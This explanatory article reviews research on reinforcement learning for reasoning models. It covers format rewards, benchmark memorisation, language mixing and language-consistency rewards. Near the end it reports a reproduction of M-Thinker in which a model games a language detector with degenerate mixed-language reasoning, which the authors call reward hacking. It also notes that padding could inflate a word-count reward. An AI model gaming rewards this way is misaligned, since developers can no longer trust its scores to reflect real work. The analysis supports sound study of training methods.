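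The 13.8-point gain from format training may mostly have come from undoing the effect of an unhelpful prompt. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the same model, without further training, solved 50.6% of these problems with Qwen's template and 69.0% without one, a difference of 18.4 points. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the team behind *Spurious Rewards*, reports that a deliberately irrelevant prompt improved the model's result by 19.4% compared with Qwen's default prompt. Both differences are larger than the gain from format training.

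*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) supports this reading for other uninformative rewards. In its replication with random rewards and rewards for incorrect answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved only to about the score that the untrained model achieves without a template. The paper attributes the apparent gains largely to adaptation to the template's format. The instruction-tuned version of the model gained very little, which makes sense if the training mainly taught the model to respond properly to a prompt.

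The choice of starting score therefore matters. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several RL papers with official or standardised results. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model when the original is given a few worked examples in its prompt. Even that may be too easy a target for Qwen's mathematics models, since they do better with no template than with examples.

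Shao and colleagues argue instead that GRPO's clipping can strengthen habits already common in a model, even when the rewards carry no useful information. One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math is reasoning in code without running it. The share of responses that did this rose from 65% to over 90% under uninformative rewards. If these responses are more often correct, accuracy rises even though the model was not rewarded for correctness.

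Memorised test questions could also explain the gains. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each problem, could reconstruct 54.6% of the 500 MATH problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains from random rewards largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards, including rewards for format alone, switch the model from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

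*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes part of this, on the grounds that its training questions did not come from any source listed for Qwen2.5-Math. But the model could still have memorised the test problems. These explanations can also be true together, because a model may recall an answer more easily when the prompt resembles text it has seen before.

Shao and colleagues found that Llama and OLMo 2, another open model family, often gained nothing from uninformative rewards. But in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Llama-3.1-8B doubled its average score when it was rewarded for correct answers. Learning a format seems to help when a model already has the ability but the prompt keeps it from showing, while a model without that ability needs information about which answers are right.

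Later work suggests that the difference is not simply between Qwen and other models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. One run added an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and another used the strings alone. The model changed differently in the two runs, although neither contained a real problem. The paper's explanation is that a prompt can draw out useful behaviour the model already has, and random updates sometimes reinforce it.

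Answer format can also affect evaluation scores. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026), a study of how much of the improvement outside a model's training subject comes from answer format, describes an example in the evaluation code for Qwen2.5-Math. If the correct option is a letter from A to E and the code hasn't extracted such a letter, it searches for one elsewhere in the response. Without this step, an untrained model could score lower than a trained model that gives the same answers more clearly.

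Format rewards are also limited in what they can teach about reasoning. When Zeng and colleagues at Tencent trained a model only on open-ended requests, it often gave its final answer with superficial reasoning or none. Adding mathematics and science questions with known answers helped, which suggests that models learn to reason usefully between the tags only when doing so improves their chance of earning another reward.

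Learning the format probably accounts for little of R1-Zero's 62-point gain on AIME. DeepSeek-V3 Base, unlike Qwen2.5, needed a template to answer questions reliably, so the template is unlikely to have lowered its score much before training. Testing DeepSeek-V3 Base on the same AIME problems with several prompts would show how much of the gain depended on the starting prompt.

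## Why reasoning models mix languages and whether it helps them

The format reward specified where R1-Zero should write its reasoning, but not which language it should use. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model sometimes combined English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. Researchers call this language mixing, and they disagree about whether it is a defect or useful, partly because the term covers two behaviours.

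### Switching languages and reasoning in another language

A model may change language partway through its reasoning. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model is asked in English how many of the first hundred positive integers are divisible by 3, 4 and 5. The model works out in English that such a number must be a multiple of 60, switches to Chinese to look for further multiples, and returns to English to conclude that there is only one. A switch can also be a single word. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Chinese solution that uses the English word "undefined" for division by zero.

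A model may also reason entirely in a language other than the question's, such as English when the user asks in Korean. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) instructed a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 to think in the language of each question. On Korean questions, only 3% of the sentences in its chains of thought were in Korean. Models that don't follow such an instruction typically think in English.

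The usual measures of language mixing detect different things. Li and colleagues count switches between languages. Wang and colleagues identify the language of each line and compute the entropy of the distribution of languages, which is zero when every line is in the same language and rises as the lines spread over several. Both measures give zero for a Korean question with reasoning entirely in English. Zhao and colleagues measure the share of sentences in the question's language, which detects this mismatch but can't distinguish one long passage in another language from dozens of short ones. DeepSeek's language-consistency reward also measures a share, but of words instead of sentences.

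Whether R1 mixes languages less than R1-Zero depends on the measure. On Chinese versions of 500 MATH problems, Li and colleagues found switches in 10.9% of R1-Zero's responses and 27.1% of R1's, although DeepSeek had trained R1 to mix languages less. They suggest that their decoding method, which always picks the most probable next token, may explain why their result conflicts with DeepSeek's account. But R1-Zero wrote a larger share of its tokens in the other language, 0.82% compared with R1's 0.38%. R1-Zero apparently switched less often but wrote longer passages in the other language, so R1 does better on the measure closest to DeepSeek's reward. Neither model switched on the English versions.

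### What causes mixing

Guo and colleagues suggest that R1-Zero mixed languages because its base model had learned mostly from Chinese and English text. That would explain why it mixed those two languages, but many models with similar training data rarely mix them. This is probably because they had two kinds of training that R1-Zero did not. They went through ordinary fine-tuning on examples written mostly in one language so that people could read them, and then training on human preferences, which rewarded similar answers.

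The accuracy and format rewards do not discourage language mixing. Suppose that two answers in a GRPO group are both correct and properly tagged, but one is entirely in Chinese and the other is half Chinese and half English. Each earns 2 points and gets the same advantage. The rewards can even encourage switching indirectly. If answers that switch languages are correct more often, their advantages will be higher on average, and switching will become more common along with whatever made those answers correct.

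Li and colleagues looked for this effect in successive checkpoints of a small R1-distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, during GRPO training. They gave each checkpoint English problems from the 500-problem MATH set:

| Training step | Responses that mix languages | Average score, mixed | Average score, unmixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 66% | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 600 | 58% | 0.66 | 0.41 |
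| 800 | 73% | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| 1,200 | 86% | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.69 | No such responses |

The early rows fit the explanation well. Li and colleagues write that mixed responses "consistently" did better, but mixed responses did slightly worse at step 1,200, and mixing still spread to every response afterwards. The samples also look small. The unrounded percentages are all multiples of 1/64, so each row may be based on 64 responses, which would mean only nine unmixed ones at step 1,200.

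A comparison of finished models also suggests that RL contributes to language mixing. On the Chinese problems, an instruction-trained Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters switched languages in 8.8% of its responses, compared with 77.4% for QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the same family, and 29.2% for its successor, QwQ-32B. Li and colleagues call RL with checkable answers the critical stage, but describe the claim as preliminary because models trained this way usually go through other training too. R1-Zero can't be reliably compared with its base model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, because the base model's responses were too rambling for its language switches to be meaningful.

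Fine-tuning can also increase mixing if the examples come from a model that mixes languages. Wang and colleagues compared R1-distilled models with the original models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned. On knights-and-knaves puzzles in six languages, average entropy rose from 0.07 to 0.23 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and two Qwen models showed smaller increases. Nearly all the increase was on questions in languages other than English and Chinese. Wang and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's fine-tuning data were mainly in those two languages.

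Measured mixing also rises with the difficulty of the mathematics. For the distilled Llama model, entropy was 0.11 on elementary, 0.32 on high-school and 0.39 on college mathematics. Nine other models showed a similar rise. Some of it may be an artefact, because harder mathematics contains more lines of symbols, which a language detector can easily misjudge. But Li and colleagues removed mathematical notation before counting, and they also found that QwQ-32B-Preview switched slightly more often per token in longer chains of thought.

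The switches suggest several reasons for mixing languages. In QwQ-32B-Preview's responses, the most common switch was to a short phrase that is more precise or compact in the other language. For example, "undefined" takes one token in English, while either Chinese equivalent takes two. The model also used English for technical terms such as "polynomial long division" and for stock phrases such as "Final Answer". Sometimes it changed language completely after running into difficulty, but it often still failed to solve the problem.

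Wang and colleagues tested whether language mixing reflects the network's internal processing by using the logit lens, which shows the word each layer would produce if it were the last. When the distilled Llama model worked on Hindi puzzles, Latin script dominated until the final layers, where Hindi's Devanagari script appeared. As the puzzles got harder, Latin script became more common in both the layers and the written reasoning, and the two shares had a correlation of 0.89. That correlation covers only seven levels of difficulty, and two quantities that both rise with difficulty will correlate whether or not one causes the other. Still, the result fits the idea that the model works mainly in English and has to translate into Hindi.

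### R1 on questions in a third language

All of R1's RL questions were in Chinese or English. As a result, the model may reason and answer in English even if the question is in neither language, which DeepSeek lists as one of R1's limitations.

Wang and colleagues tested R1 itself on the puzzles. Its entropy was 0.02 for English questions and 0.08 for Chinese ones, compared with 0.48 for French and 0.22 for Hindi, so the language-consistency reward had not eliminated mixing. Entropy was only 0.06 for Arabic and 0.01 for Japanese, which could mean that R1 reasoned consistently in either the question's language or another one. Across the models tested, final answers mostly stayed in the language of the question, so complete answers in English seem less common than English reasoning.

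Across languages, R1's accuracy did not fall as mixing increased. On puzzles with seven islanders, R1 solved 89% in French, where its entropy was highest, and 81% in Japanese, where its entropy was lowest. This doesn't show that mixing helped in French, because R1 is probably not equally proficient in the two languages.

### Why mixed answers can score lower

In *Logic-RL*, Xie and colleagues concluded that mixing languages harms reasoning. They compared the average answer rewards of their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's responses to knights-and-knaves puzzles according to the words each response contained. Responses with certain foreign words generally scored lower. *Logic-RL* therefore recommends penalising language mixing in the reward.

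This correlation could arise even if mixing does no harm. Responses containing the word "recheck" also scored lower, and Xie and colleagues say the word probably signals uncertainty about the answer. The same could be true of foreign words. If the model switches languages more often when a puzzle is hard or when it is stuck, as other models do, mixed responses will score lower even if switching makes no difference.

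Xie and colleagues also observed that Chinese words steadily became more common during training, although all the training puzzles were in English. This suggests that the words did not do serious harm, since training should have made them rarer if they regularly turned right answers into wrong ones. Xie and colleagues speculate that some Chinese tokens produce internal states that happen to lead to higher rewards, but they did not test this. They also warn that their findings come from a small set of logic puzzles.

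To measure the effect of language mixing, researchers have to change the language of the reasoning while keeping the question the same. Li and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues all did this.

### Forcing a model to stay in Chinese

Li and colleagues had QwQ-32B-Preview answer the 500 MATH problems in Chinese, once without restriction and once with every English token blocked except in mathematical expressions. Blocking English lowered accuracy from 90.6% to 85.0%, a net loss of 28 problems. This statistically significant difference (p = 0.0017) is the best evidence that mixing languages can help.

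On fill-in-the-blank questions from the Gaokao, the Chinese college entrance examination, the model instead did better when it had to stay in Chinese. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model being better at these questions in Chinese. Without any constraint, it solved 87.7% of them when asked in Chinese and 84.3% when asked in English. On AIME 2024, it solved 36.7% in Chinese and 53.3% in English. Switching to English may therefore help on problems the model handles better in English and hurt on others. Any such benefit would come from reasoning in the stronger language rather than from mixing languages.

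The English versions of the MATH problems could not show whether mixing languages helps the model. It used Chinese on only 0.6% of them, about three problems, so banning Chinese would have affected almost none of its responses.

Li and colleagues also tested individual language switches. They either blocked a switch the model was about to make or forced one where both languages were likely, and compared the final answers. In 76% of 2,670 such tests on the Gaokao questions, the switch made no difference to whether the answer was correct. In 14% the answer was right only with the switch, and in 10% only without it. Some of these changes may have nothing to do with language, because altering any word early in a long chain of thought can lead to a different answer. Replacing words with synonyms in the same language would have shown how often that happens.

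The researchers then trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether a switch would help. Using the probe to block or force switches raised accuracy by an average of 1.6 points on the MATH problems and 2.9 points on the Gaokao questions, over five random splits of the data. Each Gaokao test set contained only about 24 questions, so the gain there is less than one question per test. These gains give some support to the idea that well-timed switching helps, but they are too small to establish it.

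Blocking tokens may also reduce accuracy in itself, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. QwQ-32B-Preview had learned to reason with English available, and the block made it output a less likely word whenever it would have used English. Some of the 5.6-point drop may come from this disruption.

### Restricting the script

Wang and colleagues restricted the writing system instead of the language, because a program can easily tell scripts apart. They tested three R1-distilled models (14, 32 and 70 billion parameters) on knights-and-knaves puzzles in six languages, allowing only certain scripts in the chain of thought. The table shows the average percentage of puzzles solved. Han is the script of Chinese, and Japanese uses it alongside its own scripts.

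| Language of the puzzle | No restriction | Own script | Latin only | Han only | Latin and Han |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31 | 29 | 45 | 41 | 40 |
| Hindi | 35 | 5 | 59 | 39 | 57 |
| Japanese | 32 | 33 | 53 | 31 | 45 |
| English | 83 | 82 | 82 | 57 | 82 |
| French | 70 | 71 | 71 | 51 | 71 |
| Chinese | 66 | 65 | 56 | 65 | 66 |

For Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, the models did best when they had to reason in Latin script, which in practice probably meant English. The 70-billion-parameter model solved 33% of the Hindi puzzles when it could use any script, 71% when restricted to Latin script and 3% when restricted to Devanagari. Part of the improvement with Latin script may have come from the model finishing more often, because about a quarter of its unrestricted attempts at the Hindi puzzles never reached an answer and were counted as wrong.

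These results support reasoning in a strong language more than they support switching. Allowing both Latin and Han script, and so a mixture of English and Chinese, never beat the best single script by more than a point on average. In one striking exception, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 81% of the Arabic puzzles when allowed both Arabic and Han script, compared with 49% in Latin script. Wang and colleagues do not explain this result, and the other two models showed nothing comparable.

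For English and Chinese, the languages that matter most for R1, the restriction to one script lowered scores by only about one point. QwQ-32B-Preview lost 5.6 points, but it switched languages in 77.4% of its responses to the Chinese MATH problems, compared with 21% to 24% for two R1-distilled models. A model that rarely uses English should lose less when it can't use it. The tasks also differ, since the puzzles need little technical vocabulary.

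A restriction on scripts can't measure the effect of mixing English and French, because the two share an alphabet and a model could still answer a French puzzle in any mixture of them. Wang and colleagues also did not apply the restriction to R1, which solved at least 88% of the Hindi puzzles at every level of difficulty and so needed much less help than the distilled models.

### Steering models towards the language of the question

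Zhao and colleagues, at LMU Munich, used a gentler method in 2026. They tested R1-distilled models and models from Alibaba's later Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions in 15 languages, covering many school and university subjects. In one condition, they prompted the model to think in the language of the question. In the other, they began its chain of thought with a statement, in the question's language, that the reasoning would use that language, and did not constrain the rest.

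The opening sentence was much more effective than the instruction. For the 70-billion-parameter distilled Llama model, the share of Bengali sentences in the reasoning on Bengali questions rose from 1% to 91%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that controlling the reasoning language often lowers accuracy. Their clearest example is Yoruba, a language with little training data. When given the opening sentence, every model wrote most of its reasoning in Yoruba and lost accuracy.

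The effect on accuracy varied widely between models. The opening sentence lowered average accuracy across the 15 languages from about 60% to 55% for the distilled Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, but made almost no difference for the 32-billion-parameter version. It raised the distilled Llama model's average from about 69% to 71%, with gains of 10 or 11 points in Bengali, Hindi and Spanish. Size may explain the pattern, but the Llama model also has a different base model.

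Accuracy changes of a few points may not be due to the language of the reasoning, because the opening sentence can affect accuracy without changing the language. On Arabic questions, the Llama model wrote 83% of its reasoning in Arabic under both conditions, but its accuracy fell from 76% to 70%.

The issue also appears in Qwen3-32B, a later model. When told to think in German, it wrote about 1% of its reasoning in German and answered 76% of the questions correctly. With the opening sentence, the German share rose to 59% and accuracy fell to 67%. For Hindi, the share of reasoning in the requested language rose from zero to 67%, and accuracy also rose, from 58% to 73%. Reasoning more in the requested language can therefore lower accuracy in a language with plenty of training data and raise it in one with less, which would not be expected if reasoning in English were always better.

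A strict ban on other scripts can make a model's reasoning in a language look much worse than it is under looser control. The distilled Llama model solved 3% of the logic puzzles when Wang and colleagues allowed only Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, but it answered 75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly when Zhao and colleagues steered it towards Hindi. The gap partly reflects the tasks, because guessing gives a much higher score on multiple-choice questions. But the steered model could also use English where it needed to, and about a quarter of its sentences were not in Hindi.

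All three groups changed the language a model reasoned in after its training had finished. A model that practises reasoning in one language during RL could learn to reason without the other, and might lose less performance than these experiments suggest. DeepSeek tested that possibility by adding the language-consistency reward to training.

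## The language-consistency reward and its measured cost

The language-consistency reward, which DeepSeek added in R1's first RL stage, is a simple fraction of the words in the chain of thought:

$$r_{\text{lang}} = \frac{\text{number of target-language words}}{\text{number of words}}$$

The language-consistency reward is the proportion of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. If the target language is English and 160 of 200 words are English, the reward is 0.8. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company added this reward directly to the final reward for both reasoning tasks and general requests.

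The formula only counts words, so the position of the foreign words doesn't affect the reward. Forty Chinese words in one paragraph lower the reward as much as forty scattered through the text, although the two would read very differently. A model could also raise its reward by padding. If it adds 200 English words of filler to a 200-word text containing 40 Chinese words, 360 of the 400 words are English and the reward rises from 0.8 to 0.9.

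### What counts as a word

The simple formula is harder to apply to mathematical reasoning, which contains many things that are not clearly words of any language. Suppose a chain of thought contains 120 English words and 80 mathematical formulas. If the program counts each mathematical formula as a word outside the target language, the reward is 0.6. If it removes them first, the reward is 1. Under the first rule, a model could get a higher reward by describing its algebra in prose.

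Code causes a similar problem because programming keywords such as "return" and "while" are in English even when the surrounding text is not. A chain of thought with 150 Chinese words and a 50-word Python program scores 0.75 if the program is included in the word count and 1 if it is not.

Technical terms often cross languages too. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a Chinese solution that mentions Dijkstra's algorithm, a method for finding shortest paths, with the name in Latin letters. That is ordinary technical Chinese, and one such word in 200 lowers the reward by only 0.005. But GRPO can magnify the difference. If four answers earn the same accuracy and format rewards, and only one contains the name, that answer gets an advantage of about −1.73 and the others get about 0.58 each.

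Chinese text has no spaces between words, so the score depends on how the program divides it. Suppose a passage has 10 English words and 100 Chinese characters that form about 60 words. Counting characters gives 100/110, or 0.91, while counting words gives 60/70, or 0.86. A program that treats each unbroken run of Chinese characters as one word might count only 12 Chinese words, which gives 12/22, or 0.55.

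A question can also mix two languages, as when someone asks in English what a Chinese paragraph implies. The target language could be English, the language of the request, or Chinese, the language of most of the text. If it is English, quoting the paragraph lowers the reward, even though the model needs to discuss its wording.

In the passages that define and test the reward, DeepSeek does not explain how it divided text into words, whether formulas and code counted, how it classified borrowed terms, or how it chose the target language. R1's reasoning questions were all in Chinese or English, so a program could have identified the language of most words by their script, but DeepSeek does not say that it used this method.

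Park and colleagues give explicit rules for their own version. They remove mathematical formulas written in LaTeX and discard any remaining symbols. They then assign each word to a language by its script, with a separate category for words that mix English letters with another script. Other researchers can reproduce this count, but it can mislabel words when languages share a script. A Russian word would count as Ukrainian, and an unaccented French word as English.

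Some later rewards are all-or-nothing. In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026), a script check gives 1 to a response in one language and 0 to a mixed response. A rule like this is easy to apply, but a single borrowed name could reduce the reward to 0 unless the program makes an exception for it.

### DeepSeek's experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model

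DeepSeek measured the reward's effect with an ablation, training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model distilled from R1, for about 5,000 steps with the reward and about 5,000 without it. Guo and colleagues report that language consistency gradually declined without the reward and stayed stable with it. The model trained with the reward performed comparably on AIME, the mathematics competition, and slightly worse on LiveCodeBench, the coding benchmark.

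Guo and colleagues plot these results as curves without stating the final scores, but the axis ranges put rough limits on the effects. The axes run from about 0.86 to 1.00 for language consistency, about 0.38 to 0.50 for LiveCodeBench, and about 0.45 to 0.625 for AIME. The coding loss was therefore at most around 12 percentage points, and their description of it as "slight" suggests that it was much smaller. The figure has one curve per condition, so it does not show how much two runs with the same reward would differ by chance.

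Even without the reward, about 86% or more of the words stayed in the target language. The reward only had to prevent a mild drift, so the small loss of accuracy is not surprising. A model that would otherwise switch languages completely might lose much more accuracy.

It is also unclear why coding performance fell and mathematics performance did not. Perhaps English is more useful for planning programs, or the small difference was due to chance. DeepSeek's program may instead have counted code as English, in which case the reward would have discouraged the model from drafting code in its chain of thought on Chinese questions. The loss would then come from the counting rule, not from reasoning in Chinese. Repeating the experiment with code excluded from the count would test this.

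In the main text, DeepSeek says the experiment showed "a slight degradation in the model's performance". This is fair for coding, but it omits that mathematics performance was comparable with and without the reward. A reader could also take "the model" to mean R1, but DeepSeek measured the loss on a model with about a hundredth as many parameters.

The experiment shows that a reward based on a simple word count can keep a model in one language over a long training run without ruining its reasoning. It is much weaker evidence of how much performance R1 lost. With 671 billion parameters, R1 may be fluent enough in both languages to lose nothing, or it may have learned to benefit from switching languages in ways that a small model cannot.

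The small model also had different prior training. Guo and colleagues write that it used the same cold-start data as R1, but when describing distillation, they say they fine-tuned these models on the larger collection of about 800,000 samples, which excluded chains of thought with mixed languages. The small model had therefore probably seen far more reasoning in a consistent language than Dev1, the model that began R1's first RL stage.

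DeepSeek could have afforded to test the language reward's effect directly on R1. It estimates that training R1, excluding R1-Zero and the preparation of fine-tuning data, took 41,000 GPU hours and cost US$82,000 at rental prices. Repeating only the first RL stage without the language reward should have cost less.

### Magistral's language classifier

*Magistral* (2025) describes how the French company Mistral revised the reward for its first reasoning models. In early experiments without a language constraint, the models often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. Mistral translated 10% of its English training problems into French, Spanish, Italian, German, Chinese and Russian, and added a reward for answering in the language of the question.

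To compute this reward, a program removes LaTeX and code from the problem, the chain of thought and the answer. It then identifies the language of each part with a fastText classifier, a small trained model. If all three are in the same language, the response earns an extra 0.1. A correct, properly formatted answer earns 1 without this bonus.

This design avoids several problems with counting words. Formulas and code don't affect the score, Chinese text doesn't have to be split into words, and a borrowed name is unlikely to change the classifier's output. But a chain of thought that is 80% English will probably get the same bonus as one that is entirely English, so the bonus does less to discourage occasional foreign words.

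Mistral reports that the model closely followed the user's language while maintaining its reasoning performance. It tested Magistral Medium on AIME 2024 in seven languages:

| Language | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| English | 73.6 |
| Spanish | 69.3 |
| French | 68.5 |
| German | 66.8 |
| Italian | 66.7 |
| Russian | 65.0 |
| Chinese | 63.7 |

The model scored 4.3 to 9.9 points lower when both the question and the reasoning were in another language than when they were in English. Mistral suggests that restricting the reasoning language may be responsible, but also notes that the model had roughly similar gaps before RL. Mistral did not report a comparison run without the language reward, so these figures do not measure the reward's effect on scores.

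### When a model abandons the language of the question

In DeepSeek's experiment, training without the language reward caused a mild drift. Park and colleagues found a much larger drift, which they call cross-lingual collapse. They translated GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, into five languages and used GRPO to train small models on one language at a time. When they rewarded only correct answers, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters almost completely stopped reasoning in Ukrainian and switched to English. Its accuracy rose sharply during the switch, between about steps 100 and 250.

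They then tried several ways to prevent the switch. The table gives accuracy on Ukrainian GSM8K and the share of words in Ukrainian:

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Ukrainian words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8 | 82.9 |
| Correctness reward only | 70.9 | 0.3 |
| Added reward for the share of Ukrainian words | 62.5 | 81.6 |
| Added bonus for passing a threshold | 62.1 | 85.0 |
| Discarding mostly English responses | 63.8 | 88.0 |
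| Less varied sampling | 64.2 | 81.9 |

The reward for the share of Ukrainian words is DeepSeek's formula multiplied by 0.5. It kept the model in Ukrainian but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points, about half the gain from training. The threshold bonus goes to responses that are at least half Ukrainian and longer than ten tokens. The length requirement stops a model from earning the bonus with a few stock words.

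The last two methods do not use a language reward. One discards responses that are mostly in English before they enter the training group, and the other makes sampling less varied, so unlikely words appear less often. Accuracy was again about seven points lower than with the correctness reward alone. This suggests that most of the loss comes from keeping the model in Ukrainian, whichever method the researchers use.

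Park and colleagues write that the runs with less varied sampling still did worse than the language reward, but on these questions the run in the table did slightly better than the share reward on both measures. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the results do not show that the reward prevents the switch with the least loss in performance.

Harder questions caused a similar collapse in the use of Korean. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote 94.0% of its words in Korean after 2,000 training steps on GSM8K alone. When Park and colleagues added harder mathematics problems, the share fell to 14.5%, while accuracy on Korean versions of the 500 MATH problems rose from 27.1% to 46.7%. Without the harder problems, adding the language reward lowered the same model's accuracy on Korean general-knowledge questions only slightly, from 31.5% to 31.0%, because the model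 had mostly stayed in Korean without it.

### Why weaker languages cost more

GRPO can push a model toward reasoning in English even when no reward depends on language. Suppose the model gives eight answers to a Ukrainian question, four with English reasoning and four with Ukrainian. Three of the English answers are correct, but only one of the Ukrainian answers is. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. The advantages add up to 2 for the English answers and −2 for the Ukrainian answers, so training makes English reasoning more likely on average.

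If the model were equally good in both languages, these sums would tend to zero. The worse it is in Ukrainian, the more it gains by switching, and the more it loses when a language reward prevents the switch. Being weak in a language can also slow learning, because more groups will contain no correct answer to reward.

Park and colleagues offer some evidence that collapsed models improve by using skills they already have in English. Before training on Chinese GSM8K, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model solved 35.8% of the test problems when asked in English but not when asked in Chinese. After training, the model reasoned almost entirely in English, and the share it solved only when asked in English fell to 9.9%. Of the problems it then solved when asked in Chinese, it also solved 95.7% when asked in English.

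The amount of text available in a language does not fully predict when a model will collapse. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model stopped using Ukrainian but kept 84.1% of its words in Thai, while the small Qwen model kept 99.3% in Ukrainian but only 8.3% in Thai. An OLMo 2 model trained mainly on English stopped using all five languages, including Chinese and Japanese, which have plenty of text online.

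A large gap in ability between the two languages is not enough to cause the collapse either. After its Ukrainian training, the Qwen model solved 39.7% of the GSM8K problems in Ukrainian and 75.4% in English, yet it kept reasoning in Ukrainian. Before training, less than 1% of the words it produced were English, compared with 16% for the Llama model. RL can only reinforce English reasoning if the model sometimes produces it, which also helps explain why less varied sampling prevented the collapse.

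In *Think Natively*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter distilled model that DeepSeek used in its experiment, which makes the two studies useful to compare. Their training questions were in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. One run rewarded only accuracy, and another gave 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for using the right language, a scheme modelled on Mistral's.

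Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, made a similar comparison with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. (They are a different group from the one that restricted R1-distilled models to particular scripts.) Both groups tested their models on MMATH, a set of 374 competition and MATH problems in several languages. These are the accuracies in per cent:

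| Language | Distilled model, accuracy reward | Distilled model, language bonus added | Qwen3, accuracy reward | Qwen3, language bonus added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 65.7 | 57.9 | 41.6 | 35.0 |
| Portuguese | 66.8 | 61.5 | 39.5 | 35.1 |
| Japanese | 66.1 | 47.0 | 40.3 | 30.9 |
| Korean | 65.2 | 66.9 | 38.8 | 28.1 |
| Thai | 65.8 | 50.0 | 39.9 | 29.8 |

The bonus lowered the distilled model's average accuracy across the five languages from 65.9% to 56.6%. That average understates how much accuracy the model lost when it changed language, because it includes Korean, where the bonus had no effect on the model's language. None of the Korean responses met the consistency test, and accuracy in Korean did not fall. In the other four languages, at least 90% of responses met the test, and accuracy fell by an average of 12 points, with a 19-point drop in Japanese.

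In English and Chinese, which were not training languages in this experiment, the distilled model's accuracy was only 1.6 and 2.4 points lower, respectively, in the run with the bonus. This fits DeepSeek's finding of a small loss. It also suggests that DeepSeek's result applies to the languages its models know best rather than to languages in general.

Qwen3 lost about 4 to 7 points in French and Portuguese and 9 to 11 in the other languages. On an easier set of mathematics questions, it lost only about 2 points in French and Portuguese and 5 to 6 in the others. Harder problems need more reasoning, so there are more steps at which a weakness in the language can matter.

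Part of the loss may have a cause other than weakness in the language being tested, because Qwen3's accuracy also fell on the English version of MMATH, from 46.1% to 39.8%, when Wang and colleagues added the bonus. The model may have learned less about solving problems because it had to practise in languages it found harder, or the two runs may have differed by chance.

Other results suggest that the trade-off between language consistency and accuracy is real but has exceptions. In *LANG* (2026), a prompting method that used no language reward raised the share of consistent responses from a small Qwen model from 23.3% to 85.1%, but accuracy dropped by 11.3%. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites an experiment in which a small model's consistency fell to zero under an accuracy-only reward, and a language reward restored it without reducing accuracy.

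### Stricter rewards and gradual ones

The 0.1 bonus failed to change the language of the reasoning for the distilled model in Korean, and for a smaller 1.5-billion-parameter version in all five training languages. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a strict rule in their own training method, M-Thinker. A response scores −1 if it is badly formatted or if a language detector finds any language other than the question's in the chain of thought or the answer. A wrong answer in the right language and format scores 0, so it scores higher than a correct answer in the wrong language.

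A correct answer that passes both checks earns 1 point, plus up to 1 more. DeepSeek-V3 determines the extra amount by comparing the model's chain of thought with one it wrote in English for the same question. The more intermediate results the two chains share, the higher the reward. Zhang and colleagues hoped this would help the model carry its English reasoning into other languages.

Without the strict language rule or the comparison with English, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 50.0% accuracy across the training languages, and none of its responses were language-consistent. The language rule alone raised consistency to 99.2% but lowered accuracy to 31.7%. Adding the comparison raised accuracy to 35.6%.

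The 7-billion-parameter model lost less accuracy. M-Thinker reached 57.2% after one round of training and 61.8% after a second, compared with 65.9% for the accuracy-only run. After the second round, over 99% of its responses were language-consistent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method "almost overcomes the trade-off". But the accuracy-only model did not receive this additional training, so the remaining gap of four points probably understates the loss in accuracy.

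When Wang and colleagues reproduced M-Thinker, they also found that their model often wrote poor reasoning that contained many Chinese and English words but enough of the target language to pass the detector. The model could then earn the reward for resembling English reasoning without properly reasoning in the target language, which they describe as reward hacking. One Thai example degenerates into a meaningless word repeated many times.

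The evidence comes from a competing group's reproduction, which may differ from the original, but a stricter measurement supports it. Wang and colleagues counted correct responses with at least a given share of their lines in the target language. When they raised the required share from 80% to 95%, M-Thinker's score fell from 38.2% to 22.9%, while the score of a model trained with the simple bonus fell from 31.6% to 27.2%. M-Thinker's score therefore depended much more on responses that were only partly in the target language.

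They instead change the language gradually. They first fine-tune the model on English reasoning with 30% of the lines translated into the target language. During RL, a correct answer earns 1, plus 0.1 if enough of its lines are in the target language. Lines with only mathematics do not count. The required share starts at 10% and rises by ten percentage points, up to a limit of 95%, whenever at least 90% of the correct, well-formatted responses meet it.

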